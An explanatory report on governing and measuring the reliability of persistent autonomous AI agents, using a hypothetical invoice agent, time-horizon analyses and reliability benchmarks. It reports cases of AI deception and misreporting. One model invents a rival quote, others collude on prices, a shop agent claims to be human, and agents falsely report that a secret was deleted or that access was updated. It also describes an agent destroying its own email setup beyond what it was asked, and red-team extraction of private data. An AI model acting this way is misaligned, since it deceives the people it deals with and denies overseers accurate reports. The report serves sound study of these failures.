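# Governance frameworks for persistent autonomous AI systems: reliability and accountability

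## What is a persistent autonomous AI system, and what does it mean to govern one?

A persistent autonomous AI system is one or more AI agents that keep operating across tasks and sessions, with lasting memory, credentials or goals, and without a person approving each action. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, over several steps, towards a goal someone has set. Examples of persistent systems include a customer-support agent that handles a complaint across many conversations and a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks. Governing such a system means deciding what it may do, how people can tell whether it works, and who is accountable when it fails. A governance framework is a connected set of rules, roles, technical controls and evidence requirements for doing this throughout the system's life.

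A hypothetical company hands the routine work of processing supplier invoices to an agent for a year. The agent reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to a purchase order, updates the supplier's record when an address or bank account changes, and prepares the payment. It handles 40 invoices a day over 250 working days, or 10,000 in the year. A clerk could check any one of them in a few minutes, but the company bought the agent to avoid having clerks do this work.

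### The parts of an agent

Definitions of an agent vary, so it is easier to describe one by its parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight. The central part is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Instructions in ordinary language give the model its role and limits, such as matching every invoice to an order and never paying an invoice twice. Memory holds information from earlier work, for instance that one supplier always bills in two instalments. Planning and reasoning turn an instruction into a sequence of steps. Tools connect the model to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system; without them it could only produce text. Protocols are standard ways of communicating.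 Anthropic's Model Context Protocol links agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol links agents to each other. In governance, "protocol" has a wider sense and can mean any agreed procedure or message format, such as one for proving an agent's identity or passing on authority.

The two remaining parts, controls and logging, keep the agent within bounds. IMDA added them to its list only in May 2026, in a version that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. Controls limit what the agent may do and how freely. An access control might let the invoice agent read purchase orders but not edit them. A guardrail, which is a check on behaviour before, during or after an action, might stop a payment to a bank account that changed the same morning. A human approval holds the action until somebody agrees to it. Runtime governance is the usual term for using controls like these to check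 and constrain an agent while it operates, as distinct from testing it beforehand. Logging records what the agent did and decided. An audit log also records the authority and circumstances behind each action, so that others can check what happened.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow it to take. Its autonomy is the extent to which it decides how to pursue its goal without human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, illustrates the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. That agent can run all day in the background unsupervised, which makes it highly autonomous even though it can do almost nothing. An agent with many tools has little autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask its user what to do next. Computer-use agents have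 the widest action-space because they operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, and so can reach anything their login gives them access to.

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can require approval before a very capable model acts, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a narrow task. The essay grades autonomy by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA draws on the essay and uses four levels of human involvement.

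| Level | What the person does | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves each match, each record change and each payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | A clerk approves record changes and payments, and can step in on any invoice |
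| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or responds to failures | A clerk sees payments above a set amount and invoices the agent cannot match |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing; may audit afterwards | Payments go out, and the finance team checks a sample each month |

The top row falls outside the definition of a persistent autonomous system because a person approves every action. The agent would also be of little use, since someone would have to give 120 approvals a day to process 40 invoices with three actions each.

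One system can occupy several rows at once. In an IMDA case study, the automation company Dayos scored its internal IT tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, directly with the employee who asked, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer to sign off. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

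### What makes a system persistent

Most LLM agents are episodic, meaning they receive a task, work through it, return a result and reset. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it easier to argue that an agent is safe, because the past does not matter if the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorised. The paper defines an always-on agent as one in which state from earlier work shapes or even authorises the next action, whether or not the program runs continuously.

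Persistence also takes several forms. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists six things that can persist: conversation, tasks, memories of past encounters, skills, changes in the environment, and authority. It advises developers to report each separately. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *Agents in the Large* that the field still lacks a framework for characterising persistent agents, so any list is provisional. Four features matter most for governance: memory across sessions, standing credentials, self-triggered work, and continued operation after the model version is replaced or the employee who set the system up leaves the job. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, illustrates these features.

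OpenClaw's memory consists of plain text files on the owner's disk. It loads the long-term file when a new session opens, and a scheduled background job moves selected notes from daily files into the long-term one. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* warns that memory can preserve the context of an approval but does not enforce policy. If the invoice agent's memory contains the note "ask before changing bank details", the note reminds the model to ask but does not block the change in the payment system. Memory also makes it harder to clean up after an attack. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* recommends rebuilding a compromised agent from a known-good baseline, because a restart alone does not change the stored memory.

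Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let software act on an account, and a persistent agent keeps them between jobs. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) explains that OpenClaw by default inherits all the privileges of the user account that installs it. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says that ordinary access control assumes the principal is present, or at least in a valid session, when a transaction starts. But the invoice agent can prepare a payment at six in the morning with nobody from the finance department logged in. It should have a standing delegation, which authorises repeated or continuing work and, unlike a password alone, sets limits and provides for renewal and revocation.

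The agent also starts work without a new request. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page, first-time setup creates a job named "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default and which the owner can edit or delete. IMDA advises against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for extended periods, particularly with elevated privileges. This advice is hard to follow strictly because the default schedule continues overnight. The invoice agent starts when an email arrives, so a stranger outside the company can set it to work.

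A persistent system may also outlast the model it runs on and the people who set it up. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) describes a mismatch in robots, vehicles and medical devices, where models, prompts and tool interfaces change within days or weeks while the machines may run for years or decades. Office software has a milder version of this mismatch. When OpenClaw's upgrade tool converts an old scheduled check that uses a model outside the agent's current policy, it drops that model choice, reports the change and lets the job continue under the ordinary model selection. The job keeps its identity and run history but runs on a different model. The invoice agent could go through two or three models in its year, and the manager who wrote its instructions could leave in March. Over that time the agent can drift, meaning that its behaviour gradually moves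 away from what people tested or intended.

Running time is a poor guide to whether a system has these four features. A chatbot without lasting memory can run a session all afternoon and retain nothing from it. A coding agent that works alone for eight hours may have a great deal of autonomy, but it can then submit its code for review and stop, and its credentials can expire when the job ends. OpenClaw might be active for only a few minutes a day and still have all four features. Persistence also doesn't follow from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Both episodic and persistent systems can use models with long or short time horizons.

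### Reliability and accountability

Reliability is a property of the system: how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Accountability is a relation between parties, and the most useful account of it comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a way to establish whether European Union bodies were answerable to anyone, but found "accountability" used for transparency, efficiency, integrity and much else. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a superior or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

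On this definition, publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Punishment need not follow, but for Bovens it must be possible, and this possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Someone other than the forum may impose the sanction. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but a parliament can put pressure on the minister. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or an organisation. A company that describes its AI as accountable without naming anyone it must answer to is claiming accountability as a virtue.

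The invoice agent can generate an explanation of a payment, but it has no money or job to lose. The actor in Bovens's sense therefore has to be the company, one of its managers or the firm that built the software. Theorists disagree about why it is so hard to choose among them.

Reliability and accountability can exist without each other. Suppose the agent handles all 10,000 invoices correctly, but works under a former clerk's login and writes its log to a temporary folder that is emptied whenever the computer restarts, which was OpenClaw's default when IMDA wrote its case study. A supplier asks why its payment came three weeks late. The delay was correct because the invoice did not match the order, but nobody at the company can show this. The system is reliable but unaccountable. Now suppose the log is complete, the finance manager explains every error to an audit committee, and the committee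 can cut her bonus, but the agent still pays one invoice in fifty twice, making 200 double payments in the year. The committee's pressure may eventually get the fault fixed, but until then the system is accountable but unreliable.

### The argument for formal frameworks

The claim that persistent systems need formal governance takes a bold form in *Governed Autonomous Infrastructure (GAI) The AETHELIS Ecosystem* (2026), a preprint that has not gone through peer review. According to its abstract, the central engineering problem is shifting from making models more capable to keeping autonomous systems governable, verifiable and accountable for as long as they operate. The proposed remedy is a set of formal guarantees, with evidence that the infrastructure generates continuously. Since the preprint also presents its own AETHELIS ecosystem as the first implementation, it is better to have the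 argument in a form that does not depend on that design:

1. The longer a system acts with lasting memory, standing credentials and little supervision, the more its reliability depends on conditions that nobody tested before launch.
2. Over the same period, the link weakens between the system's actions and any person who can explain them and face consequences.
3. Careful instructions, good engineers and occasional checks do not repair these problems, because they rely on particular people being present and paying attention.
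4. Written rules, technical protocols and a theoretical basis for them can repair both, by fixing what the system may do, how its operators show that it is reliable, and who answers for it.

Therefore persistent autonomous AI systems need formal governance frameworks.

The conclusion is more or less demanding depending on what "need" and "formal" mean. "Need" might mean that a prudent company would adopt a framework, or that the law should require it to. "Formal" might mean only that the rules are written down and bind named people; in the preprint it also covers proof objects, but not complete formal verification of the system. The finance department could satisfy the modest reading with a payment policy, an approval limit and a good log. Under the most demanding reading, it would need a proof that no sequence of supplier emails can lead the agent to pay an account that nobody approved.

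## Why does failure become more likely the longer a system runs?

Even if an agent's error rate stays constant, failure becomes more likely the longer it runs, because each invoice is another opportunity for error. Suppose the invoice agent handles 99.9% of invoices correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no errors is 96% over a day of 40 invoices (0.999^40), 82% over a five-day week of 200, and about 43% over a month. Over the year's 10,000 invoices, the company should expect 10 errors, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

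| Success rate per invoice | Expected errors in 10,000 invoices | Chance of an error-free year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | 99% |

These rates are for whole invoices. If each invoice takes three actions and all three have to be right, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.97% per action to reach 99.9% per invoice. Whether 10 errors a year are tolerable depends on the kind of error. If the agent needlessly refers ten invoices to a clerk, they take perhaps an hour to process, but ten payments to the wrong bank account could cost more than the agent saves.

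### The constant-hazard model

The same arithmetic may explain why agents struggle with long single tasks. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, mainly reports an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR found that this horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that the shape of the results could be explained by a constant chance of failure during each minute a human would need to do the task. In survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail, this chance is called the hazard rate.

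The model gives the probability of completing a task as S(t) = 2^(-t/h), where t is the time the task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. With h = 12 hours, the agent completes half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. It succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 3.9 hours, 90% on tasks of up to 1.8 hours, and 99% on tasks of up to about 10 minutes.

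Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must complete. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also implies that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, since otherwise one failed subtask would not make the whole task fail.

If a clerk takes three minutes per invoice, the year's 10,000 invoices amount to 500 hours of human work. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then get about 99.7% of invoices right and make 29 errors in the year. This extrapolation is shaky because METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, and Kwa and colleagues say they do not have enough data to measure horizons confidently even at a 95% success rate.

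### Testing the model on Claude Opus 4.5

The formula's prediction was fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original paper. From the agent's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. The prediction was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model. METR's announcement, which appears in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original task suite. From that, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

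One possible reason is that the suite mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 20 hours. The suite as a whole then has a 50% horizon of about 3 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of 41 minutes. A single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

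Another possibility is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter shows whether the hazard falls (below 1), stays constant (exactly 1) or rises (above 1). The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and were below 1 for every model. They persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard, as he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A parameter of 0.6 would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too high. Ord was puzzled that the model's estimated parameter looked so ordinary when its 50% and 80% horizons were so far apart.

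But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that these curves cannot reveal how the hazard changes within a task. When the 80% horizon on a METR-style curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, provided that the tasks differ enough in difficulty. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is under a tenth. Zhao therefore compares repeated runs of the same task, because the agreement between runs indicates how much of the failure is due to the task itself. On METR's original suite, the results for all five leading models pointed towards a rising hazard. On the newer suite nine out of ten did, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people instead of estimating. The test also assumes that the runs are independent, and a "rising hazard" might just mean that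 difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. So it is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they get deeper into a task.

METR's fitting method could also account for some of the gap. METR estimates the 80% horizon by fitting a logistic curve to successes and failures and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, so errors in the human times distort the result. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for these errors might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For Opus 4.5, that would mean a predicted 80% horizon of 65 minutes and a corrected estimate of 32. METR could not rule out a reduction as large as 60% and an increase as large as 50%, and corrections of that size would eliminate the gap.

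For the invoice agent, the most important uncertainty is the error rate on short tasks. Hamilton objects that a logistic fit forces the error rate on easy tasks towards zero, whereas real systems still make some random errors. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of what METR's curve predicts, and the data are not enough to tell which is right. A company whose agent does thousands of three-minute jobs therefore can't infer its error rate from a time horizon and has to measure it on the invoices themselves.

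### The latest horizons

Time horizons have grown since Opus 4.5. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

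To locate the length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs a good number of failures around that length, but its suite has too few long tasks that the best models fail. Version 1.1 expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). With so few long tasks, a handful of results can move the estimate by hours. Individual tasks also mattered at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite and argues that a developer could train for their published topics, even by accident.

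The kind of work matters even more. METR (2026) reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. If that ratio held, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed half the time on visual tasks only 7 to 18 minutes long. The ratio predates Opus 4.6, and the gap may have narrowed since. Still, an invoice agent that has to click through a payment system may be much less reliable than one that uses the same system's software interface.

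### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations so far treat every error as final. In practice, a company can catch many errors before they do harm. If a check stops nine out of ten wrong payments, the expected number per year falls from 10 to 1, and the chance of a year without one rises to 37%. Agents also correct themselves more than they used to. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with those of a later model, and found that the later one adapted to its mistakes much better and was less prone to repeat an action that had not worked. But the agents still struggled where there was no clear feedback. Invoice work can lack such feedback, because a wrong payment looks the same as a right one until a supplier complains.

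The calculations also assume that errors are independent. An average of ten errors a year could come from ten separate slips each year, or from a misread tax rule that affects one year in ten and causes errors in 100 invoices that year. In the second case, the company has nine good years for every bad one, and checking a small sample of invoices in a good year would not reveal the problem.

Lost context is another shared cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so over a long run older instructions and events drop out unless the agent retrieves them from memory. An agent that read in January that one supplier always needs a second approval may no longer have that instruction in its context window in June. The instruction might still be in a file, but the agent has to search for it, and there may be nothing in the context window to prompt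 a search.

Finally, the error rate can change. Suppliers redesign their invoices, tax rates change and the company introduces new order codes, so the agent's work in December differs from what its developers tested. Notes also build up in the agent's memory and influence later decisions. If these changes raised the error rate steadily from 0.1% in January to 0.5% in December, the agent would make about 30 errors that year instead of 10, most of them in the second half. A new model version can also bring back old problems. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiating tactics that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. In one case, it told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist.

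### How one wrong record spreads

Memory can turn a single error into a series of errors. In March, a supplier called Norton Print emails the company to say it has changed banks. The company also buys boxes from Norton Packaging, and the agent enters the new account number on Norton Packaging's record by mistake. So far this is one error in a thousand invoices, which the 99.9% figure allows for. The agent then saves a note to memory: "Norton Packaging: new bank details confirmed by email."

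A week later Norton Packaging sends an invoice with its correct account number, which doesn't match the record. The mismatch should stop the payment, but the agent finds its note, concludes that the supplier is still using an old invoice template, and pays Norton Print. It then saves another note: "Norton Packaging's invoices show the old account. Use the one on record." From then on the agent follows this note and ignores the only evidence of the error. Norton Packaging sends an invoice every week, and when it complains in May, the agent finds nine completed payments and replies that nothing is owed.

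The first error had a probability of 1 in 1,000, but after it each further error was almost certain. If the errors had been independent, nine wrong payments in a row would have had a probability of 1 in 10^27. To undo the damage, somebody has to find the original email, the supplier record, both notes and every payment that relied on them. Correcting only the record leaves the notes in place, and replacing the model doesn't help because the new one reads the same notes. A fraudster could start the same chain with one convincing email.

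### Agents that ran a business

Simulated businesses show how agents behave over many more steps than most tests allow. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench puts an agent in charge of a vending machine, where it must order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported the newest results in August. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models also coordinated their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. An agent can thus keep a business running for a simulated year and still do things its owner would not want, which is different from the kind of breakdown that the compounding argument predicts.

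The single-agent version, Vending-Bench 2, also lasts a simulated year, and Andon Labs averages five runs per model. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the benchmark adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A run takes about 2,000 turns, according to a slide from an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026); the other benchmarks on the slide take 175 or fewer. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

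Early agents often failed to keep going. The original *Vending-Bench* study (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500, charged it $2 a day and ended a run after 2,000 messages or ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, $2,218, against $844 for the one human who tried the task for five hours. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and on average it stopped selling after 102 days. In its shortest run, the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived and could not restock the machine. It then misread the bankruptcy rule, announced that the business had closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

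In the failed runs, the agent formed a mistaken belief about a delivery, an order or a rule, kept acting on it and rarely recovered. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of its history, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and the point at which this window filled up. Newer models seem to have largely overcome these failures, as averages of $8,000 or more would be hard to reach if most runs stalled after three months. An average over five runs could still include one that collapsed, and the amounts are not directly comparable because the rules changed between versions.

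Running real businesses has been harder. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) lists its resources as a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money quickly, according to the news site SFGate, whose visit is summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

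Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August, Luna needed a reminder of the attendance policy it had written itself before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. This looks like lost context after only a few months. Luna's other mistakes were more ordinary. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report from April, mentions too many scented candles, too few staff at weekends and a loss of about $13,000. New shops with human managers also buy the wrong stock and lose money, and there is no comparable shop to measure Luna against. Barmann (2026) suspects in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the whole project is mainly marketing for Andon Labs.

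Luna compares well with its predecessor, Claudius, an agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office as part of Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025. Observer recounts that Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the journalists eventually manipulated it into giving its stock away. Luna found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them. When a job applicant remarked that its camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face, but it did not always tell applicants that it was an AI.

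The agents in these experiments mostly dealt with customers and suppliers who wanted to trade. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, let 20 AI researchers try to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. These agents ran continuously on their own virtual machines, with email, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access, and could edit their own operating instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

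The researchers documented eleven cases of failure. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, but disclosed it when asked for the text of the email that contained it. In another case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

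The study does not estimate how often agents fail or whether they fail more in the second week than in the first. People started most of the agents' actions, and the scheduled jobs often didn't run because of bugs. But in any long-running system, false reports of success undermine the error detection that is supposed to stop failures from compounding. If the invoice agent reports that it has corrected Norton Packaging's record, the finance team should check the record itself.

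## How can the reliability of an autonomous system be measured?

An average success rate doesn't show which invoices an agent gets wrong or how much each error costs. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of invoices correctly. One fails on all credit notes but nothing else, so the company can send those to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The other fails at random, so a clerk would have to check every invoice. The average also gives a needless referral the same weight as a payment to a stranger's bank account.

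Most tests of agents report only this average, often from a single run of each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) propose twelve further measures. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and industrial process control treat reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means that the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability means that its confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that the system seldom breaks its operating rules and does limited harm when it does. The study does not cover deliberate attacks or whether an agent has the right goals.

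### The twelve metrics

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks | Whether the same invoice gets the same result each time |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs | Whether every run consults the order database |
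| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, as a share of its length | Whether the bank check always comes before the payment |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls | Whether the cost per invoice is stable enough to budget for |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected faults divided by the normal rate, capped at 1 | What happens when the payment system times out |
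| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces | What happens when dates appear in a new format |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio after rewording the instructions | Whether "settle this bill" works as well as "pay this invoice" |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success | Whether "95% sure" means right 95 times in 100 |
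| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure | Whether a clerk can find the errors among the doubtful invoices |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) | Calibration and discrimination in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | How often it skips a required approval |
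| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | Whether its violations are trivial or expensive |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score, which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity, can also hide them. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of tasks still scores 0.99, which for the invoice agent would mean 100 such violations a year. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, avoids this problem by not combining the metrics.

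### Repeating the same task

Outcome consistency is the easiest metric to misread, because an agent that always fails scores the same as one that always succeeds. If the agent gets an invoice right in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give 0.04, and five out of five give 1. Zero out of five also gives 1, because the outcome never varies. For example, in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one kind on all three attempts. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others. The metric is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

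Five runs also give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent that is equally likely to pass or fail each task should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because some tasks will by chance have the same result four or five times. The formula in the study's preprint gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so the consistency figures in early reports of the study are out of date.

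Two other measures use repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance of succeeding every time. An agent with a 90% chance on each attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is only 43% (0.9^8). Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions of some code and keep one that works. For the invoice agent, pass^k is the right measure, because a correct payment on the second attempt does not bring back the money from the first. Even with three runs, scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in every run instead of at least one.

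Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the best recent data on office work in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 tasks, such as changing a booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
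| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 complete almost the same number of tasks on a single run, but Astra has more than twice as many tasks that it completes every time, because Kimi's failures are spread over more tasks. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It actually completes 47.5% of them that consistently, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. To help a company identify those tasks, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests sorting tasks into those the agent always, sometimes and never completes. The invoice company could keep the "always" group for the agent and give the others to a clerk.

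A measure of an autonomous system's reliability would have to separate results by kind of work, because success on one kind does little to predict success on another. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of runs in Li and colleagues' retail tasks but only 8% in their car insurance tasks.

Testers also have to check the records an agent leaves behind rather than rely on its messages. Li and colleagues did this by comparing the final database with the correct one. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In one failed run, an employee asked for a higher level of access to an application. The tool returned an error, but the agent told him that it had updated his access. Someone scoring only the conversation could have counted this as a success.

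### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from tau-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Tau-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

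Each model ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where possible. The team then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used another language model to grade rule violations from the run records.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where the solution paths are more open-ended. On the tracker, the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

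Some dimensions improved much more than others. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. The team suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to take the same types of action in each run, but in a different order. For the invoice agent, that could mean checking a bank account after the payment instead of before it.

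Poor discrimination is a particular problem for a company that wants clerks to review only the doubtful cases. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the scores on Princeton University's tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80% of tasks but scores only 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for identifying the tasks it gets wrong.

Robustness looks much better, but the test for faults may have been too easy. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the software around each tool makes up to three attempts to recover from a fault, which succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. With faults in 20% of calls, only about 2% of calls would pass a fault on to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). On this test, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95. Rewording the instructions separated the models more clearly, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96.

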